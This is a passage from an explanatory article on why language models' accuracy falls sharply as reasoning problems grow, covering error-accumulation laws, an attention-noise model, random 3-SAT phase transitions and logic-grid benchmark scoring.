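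A study of mathematics problems found less support. If errors are independent, a model that answers one question correctly 80 per cent of the time and another 70 per cent of the time should get both right 56 per cent of the time. *When Reasoning Meets Its Laws* (Zhang, Sun and colleagues, 2025) tested ten reasoning models on 250 pairs of unrelated questions, asked separately and joined together. On a logarithmic scale, joint accuracy typically differed from the prediction by between 69 and 237 per cent of the predicted value. Part of this gap is noise, because the study sampled only eight answers per question. A model with a true accuracy of 90 per cent will get all eight right 43 per cent of the time.

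The steps within a problem can also differ greatly in difficulty, as the few hard positions in checker jumping showed. If a solution includes one move that the model gets right only 30 per cent of the time, the whole solution cannot succeed more often than that. The outcome then depends more on which steps the problem contains than on how many. Difficulty varies less in the Tower of Hanoi, where Pushkin and Abbé found that when o4-mini received one move at a time, its error rate never exceeded 8 per cent at any position with up to 12 discs.

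In *Beyond Exponential Decay*, Arbuzov, Dong and colleagues (2025) argue similarly that accuracy over long outputs depends on a few decisive tokens, not on a uniform error rate. They add that voting among several attempts works well because errors on these tokens differ between attempts. That is true of many tasks, but not of the hard checker-jumping positions.

The evidence is mixed for AI agents, which use software tools to carry out longer tasks. *Beyond pass@1* (2026) reports 23,392 runs by ten models and concludes that success falls faster than the constant-error law predicts. Qwen3 30B, for example, succeeded on 75.8 per cent of short tasks. The law predicts 33 per cent for that model on tasks four times as long, but it achieved only 22.2. Average success across all ten models, however, fell from 76.3 per cent on short tasks to only 50.5 per cent on long ones, where the law predicts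 about 34. Averaging over models of unequal ability accounts for some of that difference.

The philosopher Toby Ord proposed in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (2025) that agents have a constant chance of failure for each minute that a human would need for the task. Each agent would then have a half-life. Ord later withdrew the idea. In *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*, he reports that agents do better on long tasks than a constant rate predicts, so their success rate falls more gradually than $p^N$ and even less abruptly.

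But success rates across many tasks can fall more slowly with task length than a constant error rate predicts, even if the agent doesn't become more reliable as it works, as *Within-task hazards of AI agents* (2026) points out. Suppose that half of all tasks carry a 1 per cent risk of error per step and the other half 10 per cent. Average success will be 63 per cent at 10 steps, 47 at 20, 34 at 40 and 22 at 80. A constant rate based on the ten-step figure would predict only 2 per cent at 80 steps. The risk never changes within any task, but nearly all the successes on longer tasks come from the easier half. Pooled success rates cannot distinguish this mix of tasks from an agent that becomes more reliable, but repeated runs of the same task can.

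The law also assumes that a model never recovers from an error. In *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, Wang, Wen and colleagues (2026) used Claude to analyse 95 failed runs by teams of agents. In 72 per cent of them, something in the record contradicted the error before the run failed, and in 88 per cent of those cases no agent acted on it. This suggests that recovery is rare, although a study of failed runs excludes agents that recovered and succeeded. *The Horizon Gap* (2026), a survey of the field, treats independent errors as a useful starting assumption, not an established law. It cites a simulated vending-machine business in which models usually made a profit, but every model had some runs that went badly wrong and rarely recovered, a split that an average success rate would hide.

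### How small attention errors could produce a plateau

Constant accuracy per step cannot explain why some models are almost perfect up to a certain length and then get much worse. *A model of errors in transformers* (Suvrat Raju and Praneeth Netrapalli, ICML 2026) derives a smooth curve with this shape.

The derivation starts from attention, the mechanism a language model uses to weight each earlier token and combine their contents. When a model adds two long numbers, each step requires only one digit from each number and a carry, so all the other digits should have zero weight. Raju and Netrapalli suppose that the weights are slightly wrong, so every irrelevant digit contributes a small error.

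The total depends on whether these errors cancel out. If they are independent, 100 errors of size 1 typically add up to about 10, the square root of 100. But there are only ten digits, so the same ones recur in a long problem. If the model makes the same error each time it processes a 7, those errors reinforce one another, and 100 of them can add up to 100. Raju and Netrapalli assume this second case, in which the typical total error grows in proportion to the problem's length *c*.

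A small error does no harm at first, because the model's last stage picks the token closest to its internal result, much as 6.9 rounds to 7. The model writes a wrong token only when the error exceeds a threshold *τ*, but one wrong token is enough to make the answer wrong. The derivation therefore tracks the largest error while the model produces its output.

That error can point in *q* directions, which roughly correspond to the plausible wrong tokens. In each direction its size follows a bell curve with mean zero and standard deviation *σc*. The accuracy *a* is the probability that the squared errors in all *q* directions add up to less than *τ*²:

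$$a(c) = \frac{\gamma\left(\frac{q}{2},\ \frac{q}{2rc^2}\right)}{\Gamma\left(\frac{q}{2}\right)}, \quad r = \frac{q\sigma^2}{\tau^2}$$

Here Γ is the gamma function and γ the lower incomplete gamma function, which adds up the part of the distribution below the threshold. The parameter *r* measures how noisy the model is relative to the error it can tolerate. When *q* is 2, the formula reduces to

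$$a(c) = 1 - e^{-1/(rc^2)}$$

The table uses this version with *r* = 0.0001 and compares it with a constant-error curve that has the same accuracy at length 100.

| Length | Attention-noise formula | Constant step accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 25 | 100% | 89% |
| 50 | 98% | 80% |
| 100 | 63% | 63% |
| 200 | 22% | 40% |
| 400 | 6% | 16% |
| 800 | 2% | 3% |

The left-hand curve looks like a collapse, even though the formula is smooth and the noise grows steadily with length. The mechanism includes a threshold, but the size of the error varies between problems, so they cross the threshold at different lengths.

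The fall is steeper when *q* is larger. For accuracy to fall from 90 to 10 per cent, the length has to increase 22-fold under the constant-error law, but only 4.7-fold when *q* is 2 and 1.6-fold when *q* is 14. If *q* grew without limit, the curve would approach a vertical step at a length of $1/\sqrt{r}$, and the formula would describe a phase transition. But the derivation gives no reason for *q* to grow as problems get longer, so this is also a crossover, though it can be very steep.

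For very long problems, accuracy under the formula is proportional to $c^{-q}$. With *q* = 2, doubling the length, for example from 400 to 800, divides accuracy by about four. The paper's main text gives an exponent twice as large, which doesn't match the formula or the expansion in the appendix. With either exponent, accuracy eventually falls more slowly than under the constant-error law, so a model should still occasionally solve a very long problem.

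### Eight repetitive tasks

Raju and Netrapalli tested the formula on Gemini 2.5 Flash, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek-R1, with thinking turned on, using about 200,000 prompts. The eight tasks were reversing a list, repeatedly multiplying and adding small numbers, choosing non-adjacent list items with the largest sum, the Tower of Hanoi, multiplication, and three kinds of addition. The formula matched the measured accuracy well in nearly every case.

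The Tower of Hanoi test is the most relevant to the Apple team's results. The models had to write the first *c* moves for ten discs with scrambled labels, and the prompt contained an algorithm. For move 12, for example, the model writes 12 in binary as 1100, finds the last 1 in the third place from the right, and moves the third-smallest disc. Accuracy still collapsed as *c* increased. In the fitted curves, it fell to 50 per cent at about 130 moves for Gemini 2.5 Pro, 70 for Flash and 37 for R1. Since the models didn't have to work out a strategy, the failures must have come from carrying out the steps.

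A curve like $p^N$, which would result if errors at each output token were independent, fitted the results badly. The new formula fitted better partly because it has two adjustable parameters instead of one, but even with *q* fixed at 2 it has a plateau, which $p^N$ lacks.

The results are weaker evidence for the mechanism. A version with uncorrelated attention errors, which grow with the square root of the length, fitted just as well on average. Raju and Netrapalli prefer correlated errors because the fitted *q* is then small enough to be a count of plausible wrong tokens. But the values are sometimes hard to interpret that way. On the repeated multiply-and-add task, *q* was 13.9 for Flash and 1.0 for Pro, although both models had the same possible answers. On one version of addition, it was 0.56 for Pro, which would mean less than one plausible wrong token.

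Changing the prompt gave more direct support. If models fail because they attend to the wrong digits, labelling the digits should help. Raju and Netrapalli asked Flash to turn each number into a polynomial before multiplying, which labelled each digit with a power of *x* showing its place. Flash then did better than Pro did with the ordinary prompt, and the fitted noise *r* fell from 0.022 to 0.0038. But the new prompt also changed the method of multiplication, so the labels may not explain all of the improvement.

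The formula failed completely on one task, Gemini 2.5 Pro's ordinary addition, where the errors were erratic. Raju and Netrapalli suggest that Pro uses different methods for numbers of different lengths. They tested this with a prompt that avoided the word "addition" and specified each operation on the digits, and the formula then fitted. This supports their explanation but also limits where the formula applies, because when the prompt doesn't specify a method, as is normally the case, a model's accuracy need not follow any single smooth curve.

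### From repetitive computation to deduction

All eight tasks repeat a known operation on a small set of symbols, and each step depends on only a few tokens. Raju and Netrapalli leave open whether the formula applies to other kinds of task. In a logical proof, the steps differ and the solver has to choose which premises to combine, so applying the formula to deduction is an extrapolation.

The results from *Logical Phase Transitions* allow a rough check of the simpler law. After correction for guessing, Gemma 3 27B solved about 90 per cent of the easiest problems and 24 per cent of those in the sixth difficulty bin. If the easiest problems take two steps, the model's accuracy per step is about 0.95. At that rate, its success would not fall to 24 per cent until proofs were about 27 steps long. Even if the easiest problems take only one step, proofs would have to be about 14 steps long, whereas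 the difficult Kaizen problem needs only six or seven. A constant chance of error per step is therefore unlikely to explain the drop, and the model probably became less accurate at each step as the problems grew more complex. Attention noise could have this effect, since harder problems tend to contain more premises that are irrelevant to any given step. But a formula with two free parameters could fit many steep declines measured at only nine points, so a good fit would not show that noise was the cause.

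## The case that the threshold belongs to the problems

A model's accuracy could also drop because the problems themselves go through a phase transition at a critical ratio of constraints to unknowns. The best-studied example is random 3-SAT, a form of Boolean satisfiability that researchers have used to test both conventional programs and language models.

### A small satisfiability problem

In a satisfiability problem, the task is to decide whether some choice of true or false for each variable meets every constraint. The constraints, called clauses, might be "A or B", "not A or C" and "not B or not C". Of the eight possible combinations of values for A, B and C, two meet all three clauses: A and C true with B false, or B true with A and C false. Adding the clause "not A or not C" rules out the first combination and adding "not B or C" rules out the second, so the five clauses together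 are unsatisfiable.

Deduction problems can be restated as satisfiability problems. A statement follows from a set of premises exactly when the premises and the statement's negation cannot all be true at once. Choosing between "true", "false" and "uncertain" therefore takes two satisfiability checks, one with the statement added to the premises and one with its negation.

### Random 3-SAT and its critical ratio

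In 3-SAT, every clause joins three variables with "or", and any of them can be negated. To make a random formula, a program picks three variables for each clause and negates each with probability one half. The control parameter is *α*, the number of clauses *M* divided by the number of variables *N*.

Each clause rules out one of the eight ways to set its three variables, so a formula with $N$ variables and $M$ clauses has on average $2^N (7/8)^M$ solutions. With ten variables, that is 269 solutions at 10 clauses, about 5 at 40 and 0.3 at 60. The average falls below 1 at 5.19 clauses per variable. But the share of large formulas that can be satisfied drops from almost all to almost none near 4.27 clauses per variable. Above that ratio, nearly all formulas have no solutions, but a few have a great many, which keeps the average up.

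*Hard and Easy Distributions of SAT Problems* (Mitchell, Selman and Levesque, 1992) found that the hardest formulas for a conventional solver lie near the same ratio. With few clauses, a solver soon finds one of the many solutions. With many clauses, its first few choices lead to contradictions, so it quickly shows that there is no solution. In between, solutions are rare or absent and contradictions appear only after a long series of choices, so the solver has to back up and try again many times. Crawford and Auton (1996) saw this easy-hard-easy pattern in formulas with 200 variables. Researchers have since used counts of a solver's dead ends to rank logic grid puzzles by difficulty.

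### Why this counts as a phase transition

The share of formulas that are satisfiable falls as the ratio of clauses to variables rises, and it falls more steeply for larger formulas. Larrabee and Tsuji (1992), in *Evidence for a Satisfiability Threshold for Random 3CNF Formulas*, found that adding variables raised the satisfiable share at every ratio below 4.2 and lowered it at every ratio above, so the curves for different sizes cross near 4.2.

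Scott Kirkpatrick and Bart Selman used finite-size scaling to describe this in *Science* in 1994, in *Critical behavior in the satisfiability of random boolean expressions*. A companion paper by Kirkpatrick, Gyorgyi and colleagues, *The Statistical Mechanics of k-Satisfaction*, gives the calculation. They generated 10,000 formulas for each point on their curves, with up to 100 variables, and replaced the ratio with a rescaled variable:

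$$y = N^{1/\nu}\,\frac{\alpha - \alpha_c}{\alpha_c}$$

Here $\alpha_c$ is the ratio at which the curves cross, and *ν* sets how fast they steepen as $N$ grows. With $\alpha_c$ = 4.17 and *ν* = 1.5, the curves for all sizes coincided when plotted against *y*, so the range of ratios over which the drop happens shrinks in proportion to $N^{-2/3}$. The fit also gives the ratio at which half the formulas are satisfiable, which is higher for small formulas.

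| Variables | Ratio at which half are satisfiable | Width of the drop, relative to 10 variables |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 4.84 | 100% |
| 20 | 4.59 | 63% |
| 50 | 4.40 | 34% |
| 100 | 4.31 | 22% |

Mathematicians have since proved much of this. Friedgut showed that the drop becomes a vertical step as *N* grows. *2+ P-SAT* points out that this result leaves open whether the step settles at one ratio or keeps shifting with *N*. For 2-SAT, which has two variables per clause, the step is at a ratio of exactly 1, and *The Scaling Window of the 2-SAT Transition* proves how fast the drop narrows. *Proof of the satisfiability conjecture for large k* (2014), by Jian Ding, Allan Sly and Nike Sun, proves that the step settles at a fixed ratio when clauses are long enough.

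For 3-SAT itself, proofs place the threshold within a range. *On the satisfiability of random 3-SAT formulas with k-wise independent clauses* (2024) lists the best bounds then known as 3.52 and 4.49. *An upper bound of 4.268 for the random 3-SAT satisfiability threshold* (2026) has since lowered the upper bound almost to 4.267, the value that methods from statistical physics predict.

Wilson proved in *The empirical values of the critical k-SAT exponents are wrong* that *ν* must be at least 2 for 3-SAT, so one of the original estimates was wrong. Many clauses contain a variable that appears nowhere else, and setting that variable satisfies the clause without affecting any other, so these clauses are irrelevant to the answer. The number of relevant clauses varies by chance between formulas with the same ratio, typically by about the square root of *N*, which prevents the step's width from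 shrinking faster than $N^{-1/2}$. The transition is still real, but even 10,000 formulas per point gave the wrong rate of sharpening because the formulas were too small.

Problems at a critical point also aren't necessarily hard. Efficient methods solve 2-SAT at every ratio, including its critical ratio of 1. Kirkpatrick and colleagues note that some very hard problems, such as the travelling salesman problem, have no boundary where the hard cases cluster. *On the Complexity of Unsatisfiability Proofs for Random k-CNF* questions whether the peak in solvers' effort is a critical phenomenon of the kind physicists study.

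### Five language models on small formulas

In *Have Large Language Models Learned to Reason?* (2025), Hazra, Venturato and colleagues tested whether language models also do worst near the threshold. They generated formulas with 3 to 10 variables and ratios from 1 to 11, and drew a test pool of about 5,000. In one version, each clause became a person's food preferences. For example, Jay likes nachos and ratatouille and dislikes pie, so he is happy if the order includes nachos or ratatouille, or leaves out pie. The model had to find an order that pleased everyone or return empty lists if none existed. Another version gave the clauses as lists of numbers. A conventional solver checked the answers.

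The models were GPT-4o, Gemini 2.0 Flash, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, DeepSeek V3 and the reasoning model DeepSeek R1, all now old. Accuracy was high at low ratios, fell to about 10 per cent in the hard region, and recovered at high ratios. R1 did much better, and was more accurate in the hard region than the other models were in the easy regions.

The recovery in accuracy conflicts with an explanation based on errors simply accumulating. Utsho and colleagues estimate the chance of solving a formula as $p_c^M$, where $p_c$ is the probability of satisfying one clause and $M$ is the number of clauses. Under this estimate, every added clause lowers accuracy, so accuracy could never recover. Hazra and colleagues conclude that the inherent hardness of the problems explains the decline better than size or depth alone.

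However, the formulas were too small to tie the dip to the critical ratio itself. With three variables, only eight different clauses are possible, and a formula is unsatisfiable only if it contains all eight. Half of random formulas contain all eight at about 19 or 20 clauses, a ratio of about 6.5. Pooling such formulas with ten-variable ones spreads the transition over a wider range of ratios. Ten variables also allow only 1,024 assignments, which a program can check one by one almost instantly, so a combinatorial explosion does not explain the models' failures.

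The number of solutions better explains the results on satisfiable formulas. In both the easy and hard regions, the ordinary models did better when a larger fraction of all assignments satisfied the formula. That fraction averages $(7/8)^M$, which declines smoothly as the number of clauses, $M$, grows. GPT-4o's written working fits this explanation, because the model made one choice after another without going back, which usually succeeds only when there are many solutions.

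R1's accuracy hardly depended on the number of solutions. It searched systematically, backtracked after contradictions and used several of the shortcuts built into conventional solvers. It failed when it stopped before completing the search or made slips, such as considering only 47 of 48 clauses. Its output also got longer as the ratio rose. Past the threshold, where a conventional solver's effort falls, R1's output stayed long because it tried several approaches before concluding that there was no solution.

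Finally, the researchers had GPT-4 Turbo translate the food preferences into a formula, which they passed to a conventional solver. Accuracy then reached nearly 100 per cent at every ratio. The models could evidently parse the problems, so the dip came from searching for a solution.

### How guessing can look like skill

Away from the threshold, a model can score well without solving anything, because nearly all formulas on the same side of it have the same answer. The table gives the accuracy of four crude rules on large formulas when the question is only whether a solution exists. The last column covers pairs of formulas that differ by one small edit, with one satisfiable and the other not, and shows how often each rule gets both right.

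| Rule | Well below the threshold | At the threshold | Well above | Both of a pair |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always answer "satisfiable" | 100% | 50% | 0% | 0% |
| Always answer "unsatisfiable" | 0% | 50% | 100% | 0% |
| Answer "satisfiable" if the ratio is below 4.27 | 100% | 50% | 100% | almost 0% |
| Toss a coin | 50% | 50% | 50% | 25% |

The third rule counts only clauses and variables, yet it reproduces the easy-hard-easy pattern. The first rule ignores the formula, and its accuracy equals the share of satisfiable formulas. That share has a true phase transition that sharpens as formulas grow, so the rule's accuracy does too. A transition in a model's accuracy can therefore come entirely from the test set.

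Requiring an actual solution prevents this kind of guessing below the threshold but not above it, where the right response is an empty answer. Hazra and colleagues describe models that called a large formula impractical to solve by hand and returned an empty answer, which is correct whenever the formula is unsatisfiable. They suggest that models may associate long prompts with unsatisfiability. This can't explain everything, because every model except R1 had trouble recognising unsatisfiable formulas in the yes-or-no version. Still, some of the recovery in accuracy past the threshold probably came from guessing.

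The 2-SAT results support the same conclusion. The ordinary models' accuracy dipped near a ratio of one clause per variable, although conventional programs solve 2-SAT easily there. A model that relies on the number of clauses would do badly near that ratio because the number no longer predicts the answer. Long chains of implications also form near the threshold, so their length could partly explain the dip. R1 was nearly perfect on 2-SAT and showed no dip.

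### Newer models and larger formulas

*Satisfiability Solving with LLMs* reports a similar experiment from 2026, by Zhang and colleagues (not the Zhang group that devised LoCM). They used formulas with 75 variables, 320 at each of five ratios from 3.5 to 5.5. Most models answered "satisfiable" almost regardless of the ratio, so their accuracy was close to 100 per cent at 3.5 and fell towards zero from 5.0 upwards, with no recovery, as the first rule in the table predicts. Only GPT-5's answers broadly followed the true share of satisfiable formulas, but they shifted more gradually than that share and at higher ratios.

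To remove the benefit of guessing, Zhang and colleagues built 70 pairs of the kind described above for each number of variables. They started from unsatisfiable formulas with ratios between 3.5 and 4.0 and made each one satisfiable by changing or deleting a single item. With 25 or more variables, most models scored around 50 per cent on individual formulas, but non-reasoning models typically got both formulas right in under 20 per cent of pairs. Random guessing would get both right in about 25 per cent, which suggests that the non-reasoning models kept giving the same answer.

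GPT-5 got 79 per cent of pairs right with 25 variables and 35 per cent with 50, though the second figure is uncertain because about 80 per cent of the runs at that size did not finish. The researchers describe the decline as smooth. The ratios stayed below the critical ratio of 4.27 throughout, so the decline must have a cause other than crossing it, such as the extra searching that larger formulas require.

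The researchers also converted the formulas into an equivalent graph problem called vertex cover, which asks whether a limited number of points can touch every link. The standard conversion turns a formula with 25 variables and 95 clauses into a graph with 335 points. On pairs with 25 variables, GPT-5's score fell from 79 per cent on the formulas to about 27 per cent on the graphs. The conversion preserves the answer, so the difference must come from how the model handles the new format, including its length.

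### Equivalence chains without meaning

*How Well Do LLMs Perform on the Simplest Long-Chain Reasoning Tasks* (Zheng, Wu and colleagues, 2026) uses a problem that has critical points but needs very little searching. The model gets a list of equations between meaningless variables, such as a1 = a4 and a4 = a7, and must say whether two of the variables are equal. The depth is the number of equations in the shortest chain between them, which is 2 for a1 and a7.

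A program includes each possible equation with probability *p*. With *n* variables, a large group of equal variables begins to form at *p* = 1/*n*, and nearly all variables belong to one group by *p* = ln *n*/(*n* − 1). For 144 variables, these points correspond to about 72 and 358 equations. The longest chains occur near the first point because adding more equations creates shortcuts.

DeepSeek-V3.2 without thinking erred most often near the second critical point, where its error rate exceeded 90 per cent. Zheng and colleagues attribute this to the "structural chaos" of the problem. A simpler explanation is that the model mostly checked whether the equation was in the list and otherwise answered "no". With 144 variables, that rule would be wrong on about 62 per cent of pairs when each variable appears in two equations on average, 95 per cent at five and 86 per cent at 20. The rule's error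 rate would peak just past the second critical point, which is at about five equations per variable.

The results by depth support this. The model was wrong on 4.4 per cent of pairs stated to be equal in the list, 58 per cent at depth 2 and about 85 per cent at depth 3. All pairs with a connecting chain are equal, so an error rate of 85 per cent, compared with 50 per cent for random guessing, means the model usually answered "no". The peak therefore occurs where the correct answer is almost always "yes" but few of the equations being tested are in the list.

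The reasoning model R1 behaved differently. Its error rate peaked at only about 3.4 per cent, near the first critical point, where chains are longest. The rate rose from 0.04 per cent at depth 3 to 0.78 per cent at depth 7. Zheng and colleagues attribute this rise to errors accumulating along the chain, but a constant chance of error per step would give only about 0.09 per cent at depth 7. R1 seems to have been more likely to err at each step on deeper problems, although rates this low rest on very few errors. The newer DeepSeek-V3.2 with thinking and GPT-5-mini erred at most about 1 per cent of the time on problems with 144 variables.

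### Depth has no critical ratio

A dip in accuracy near the problems' critical point shows that a model is sensitive to something that changes there, such as the amount of search required, the number of solutions or the mix of correct answers. The transition is a property of the problems, since researchers can locate it with a conventional solver and no language model. The dip is not evidence that the model has a critical point of its own.

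A decline with depth is different because nothing in the problems changes abruptly as the chain of deductions grows. A chain of eight repeats the same operation one more time than a chain of seven, and the test's designer decides how many answers are "true" at each depth. If accuracy collapses between seven steps and eight, the cause must be the model, the scoring or some other feature that varies with depth.

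The critical ratio in random 3-SAT is a poor explanation for the accuracy collapse in *Logical Phase Transitions*. The problems in that paper came from checked proofs, not random sets of sentences, and LoCM adds up operators and steps instead of dividing constraints by unknowns. Gemma 3 27B's accuracy also stayed low in the hardest bins, whereas problems past the threshold become easier again for a conventional solver. English deduction problems could still contain a hidden threshold, since *Natural Language Satisfiability* (2025) found one in randomly generated sets of English sentences. In those sets, the chance that all the sentences can be true together is near one half only within a narrow band of ratios of sentences to nouns.

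Depth alone need not cause a collapse either. *The Logic Chain Breaking Point* (2026) tested sixteen models on chains of if-then rules about random symbols, with no irrelevant rules. Most models still followed the chain reliably at 128 steps. The weakest small reasoning model scored 70 per cent at that length, and gpt-oss 20B, a larger one, was right in every run that finished. The chains in the equivalence problems are much shorter, but they are surrounded by irrelevant equations, which make the next link harder to find. The shuffled lists in the graph-search experiments had the same effect.

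## Does the drop survive a change of scoring?

If strict marking causes the sharp drop, giving partial credit for the same answers should make the decline gradual. Logic grid puzzles allow this test because a program can check each cell of the answer separately. *ZebraLogic* (Lin, Le Bras and colleagues, 2025) tested models on 1,000 such puzzles and reported both the share of puzzles solved and the share of cells filled correctly.

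### A thousand grids in 25 sizes

Each puzzle has two to six houses in a row and two to six attributes, such as the resident's name, drink and hobby. There are 40 puzzles of each size. A program makes each puzzle by filling in a random grid, listing clues that are true of it, and removing clues as long as the rest still allow only that solution.

One small puzzle has three residents, Eric, Peter and Arnold, who drink milk, water or tea and enjoy photography, cooking or gardening. The cook lives directly to the left of the milk drinker, who does not live in the second house. The milk drinker must therefore live in the third house and the cook in the second. Eric drinks milk, Arnold drinks water, and neither Arnold nor the photographer lives in the first house. So Peter lives in the first house, drinks tea and enjoys gardening, Arnold is the cook in the second house, and Eric is the photographer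 in the third.

Lin and colleagues measured difficulty in two ways. The first is the search space, the number of ways to fill the grid if each value appears once. For *N* houses and *M* attributes, this is $(N!)^M$, which gives 216 for the puzzle above and about 10<sup>17</sup> for a 6 × 6 grid. For the second, they ran Z3, a conventional solver, 32 times on each puzzle and averaged the number of contradictions that forced it to backtrack. Most models struggled beyond about 10<sup>7</sup> possible grids or 20 contradictions.

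The table gives the percentage of puzzles solved in each size band. Small puzzles have fewer than a thousand possible grids, medium ones up to a million, large ones up to ten billion, and X-Large ones more. All five models date from 2024 or early 2025, and o1's figures are the best of three runs.

| Model | Small | Medium | Large | X-Large | All puzzles | All cells |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
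| o1 | 97.2 | 92.1 | 78.0 | 42.5 | 81.0 | 78.7 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 98.4 | 95.7 | 73.5 | 28.5 | 78.7 | 80.5 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 84.7 | 28.9 | 4.0 | 1.0 | 36.2 | 54.3 |
| GPT-4o | 80.0 | 19.6 | 2.5 | 0.5 | 31.7 | 50.3 |
| GPT-4o mini | 58.8 | 4.6 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 20.1 | 41.3 |

GPT-4o's score falls by 60 points between the small and medium puzzles. The reasoning model o1 declines later, with its biggest drop, 35.5 points, between the large and X-Large puzzles.

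### What the cell scores imply about size

Although every cell in a solved puzzle is correct, o1 solved 81.0 per cent of the puzzles but got only 78.7 per cent of the cells right. This happens because the scoring program, Hugging Face's *eval utils*, pools the cells of all the puzzles, so a 6 × 6 grid counts nine times as much as a 2 × 2 grid. The program also marks every cell in a puzzle as wrong if it cannot parse the answer.

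| Band | Puzzles | Cells | Cells that a random arrangement gets right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small | 320 | 2,520 | 43% |
| Medium | 280 | 3,800 | 27% |
| Large | 200 | 3,880 | 22% |
| X-Large | 200 | 5,800 | 18% |

The X-Large puzzles, on which o1 did worst, make up a fifth of the puzzles but 36 per cent of the cells.

Lin and colleagues report cell scores only for the whole set, but counting cells sets limits on the score in each band. GPT-4o got about 8,050 of the 16,000 cells right. The 256 small puzzles it solved, out of 320, contain at least 1,800 cells, so it got at least 71 per cent of the 2,520 small cells right. It therefore got between 41 and 46 per cent of the cells right in the other three bands together. By the same reasoning, o1 got at least 95 per cent of cells right on small puzzles and at most 68 per cent on X-Large ones, assuming that its two scores come from the same run.

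The drop remains with partial credit, but it is smaller. GPT-4o's whole-puzzle score falls from 80 per cent on small puzzles to 9 per cent on all larger ones, while its cell score falls to a little over 40 per cent. These bounds are too loose to show whether cell accuracy declines smoothly from one size to the next.

Bruun and Smart (2025) report both puzzle and cell scores for individual sizes in *MultiZebraLogic*. They tested 100 puzzles per size, each with five irrelevant clues such as "Snails are molluscs". The reasoning model o3-mini solved 73 per cent of puzzles with five houses and three attributes, and 42 per cent of those with four houses and five attributes. Its cell scores were 80 and 66 per cent. Partial credit reduces the drop from 31 points to 14. Part of that reduction comes from guessing, since a random arrangement gets a fifth of the cells right with five houses and a quarter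 with four. With a correction for guessing, the cell score falls by about 20 points.

### Wrong cells come in groups

If errors in different cells were independent, the gap between cell accuracy and puzzle accuracy would be much bigger. A model with a cell accuracy of 0.98 would get all 25 cells right in 60 per cent of 5 × 5 grids. With a cell accuracy of 0.95 it would solve 28 per cent, and with 0.90 only 7 per cent. On X-Large puzzles, o1's cell accuracy was at most 0.68. At that accuracy it would solve about one 5 × 5 grid in 15,000, but it solved 42.5 per cent of the X-Large puzzles.

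Errors are not independent, partly because each value appears only once. Putting Eric in the wrong house displaces someone else, so a grid that follows the rules can never have exactly one wrong cell. The clues also link the attributes. Suppose a solver of the three-house puzzle reads the cooking clue backwards and puts the cook to the right of the milk drinker. Eric and his milk move to the first house. If Arnold stays in the second, Peter and his tea end up in the third, so one misreading makes four of the nine cells wrong.

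Errors are strongly grouped in Bruun and Smart's results. On the 4 × 5 puzzles, o3-mini's cell score had a standard deviation of 0.4 across puzzles. With independent errors and the same average, it would be about 0.11. Most grids were therefore either entirely right or badly wrong. On the 58 per cent of puzzles it failed, o3-mini got only about 41 per cent of the cells right on average.

Multiplying accuracies predicts the share of puzzles solved better on the smallest puzzles. With two houses, each attribute has only two possible arrangements, so its two cells are either both right or both wrong. GPT-4o mini got 70 per cent of cells right on puzzles with two houses and three attributes. If its errors on different attributes were independent, it would solve 0.7<sup>3</sup>, or 34 per cent, of these puzzles. It solved 36 per cent.

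Exact match exaggerates a decline most when a growing number of small, scattered errors spoil otherwise good answers. But o3-mini mostly went from solving the whole grid to getting less than half of it right, which is a large loss under partial credit too. This weakens the argument that the choice of metric explains the drop on larger grids.

### Missing answers

Partial credit can also be misleading if a model reaches its output limit before it answers. *From Natural Language to Exact Cover* (Skaisgiris, Pammer and colleagues, 2026) tested several openly available models on the same 1,000 puzzles with a limit of 4,096 output tokens. Qwen3 30B Instruct's accuracy appeared to collapse as the puzzles grew, from 99.4 per cent on the small puzzles to 95.7 on the medium, 55.0 on the large and 6.5 on the X-Large ones.

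The model's cell score was 54.3 per cent, although it solved 70.9 per cent of the puzzles. The solved puzzles contain at least 52 per cent of all cells, so if the team pooled cells in the usual way, the model got at most about 5 per cent of the cells in the unsolved puzzles right. Filling those grids at random would get nearly 20 per cent right. Most of the failures were therefore probably missing or unreadable answers. This means the output limit probably accounts for much of the collapse, and partial credit would not remove it.

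The same team built 400 larger puzzles, with seven or eight houses and five to ten attributes, and raised the limit to 30,720 tokens. gpt-oss-20b ran out of tokens on every puzzle before returning a solution. Qwen3 30B Instruct solved 0.5 per cent of the puzzles and got 14.6 per cent of cells right, about the same as filling them in at random. When Qwen3 only had to translate the clues for a conventional solver, with feedback on faulty translations, the combined system solved 88.5 per cent of the original X-Large puzzles. This suggests that most of the difficulty lay in working out the solution and writing it down within the limit rather than in understanding the clues.

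### What 128 attempts reveal

A model that scores near zero on single attempts can still have a small chance of success, as GPT-3 did in the arithmetic tests. Lin and colleagues tested for this by sampling up to 128 answers per puzzle from GPT-4o. The table again gives percentages of puzzles solved.

| GPT-4o | Small | Medium | Large | X-Large |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One attempt | 80.0 | 19.6 | 2.5 | 0.5 |
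| Any of 32 attempts right | 98.4 | 81.1 | 28.0 | 2.5 |
| Any of 128 attempts right | 99.7 | 92.9 | 49.0 | 7.0 |
| Majority vote over 128 | 84.7 | 32.1 | 7.5 | 0.0 |

Luck cannot explain the result on large puzzles. Even the smallest of them has 1.7 million possible grids, so 128 blind guesses would solve fewer than one puzzle in 10,000. GPT-4o therefore had some ability to solve about half of these puzzles, although it scored only 2.5 per cent on single attempts.

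That ability varies a lot between puzzles of similar size. If every large puzzle had a 2.5 per cent chance of success per attempt, 128 attempts would solve 96 per cent of the puzzles, but only 49 per cent were solved. For most of the X-Large puzzles, the results are consistent with either a tiny chance of success or none. A 0.06 per cent chance per attempt on every X-Large puzzle would be enough to produce the 7 per cent observed.

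Such a small success rate is useful only if there is a way to pick out the right answer. For logic grids, a program can check a proposed solution against the clues almost instantly. Without a checker, most of the gain disappears. Majority voting raised the overall score from 31.7 per cent to about 38 per cent but solved none of the X-Large puzzles with 128 attempts. Asking GPT-4o to look for mistakes in its own answer raised the score to 33.0 per cent, and asking again lowered it to 32.1 per cent.

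The collapse also persists with extra attempts, though it occurs at larger puzzle sizes. With 128 attempts, accuracy still falls from 93 per cent to 49 and then to 7 as the puzzles grow.

### Questions with a single label

The metric explanation is weaker for questions whose answer is "true", "false" or "uncertain". Each answer in the dataset behind the claim of logical phase transitions is one of these labels, so the collapse in accuracy there cannot come from exact match requiring many parts of an answer to all be right.

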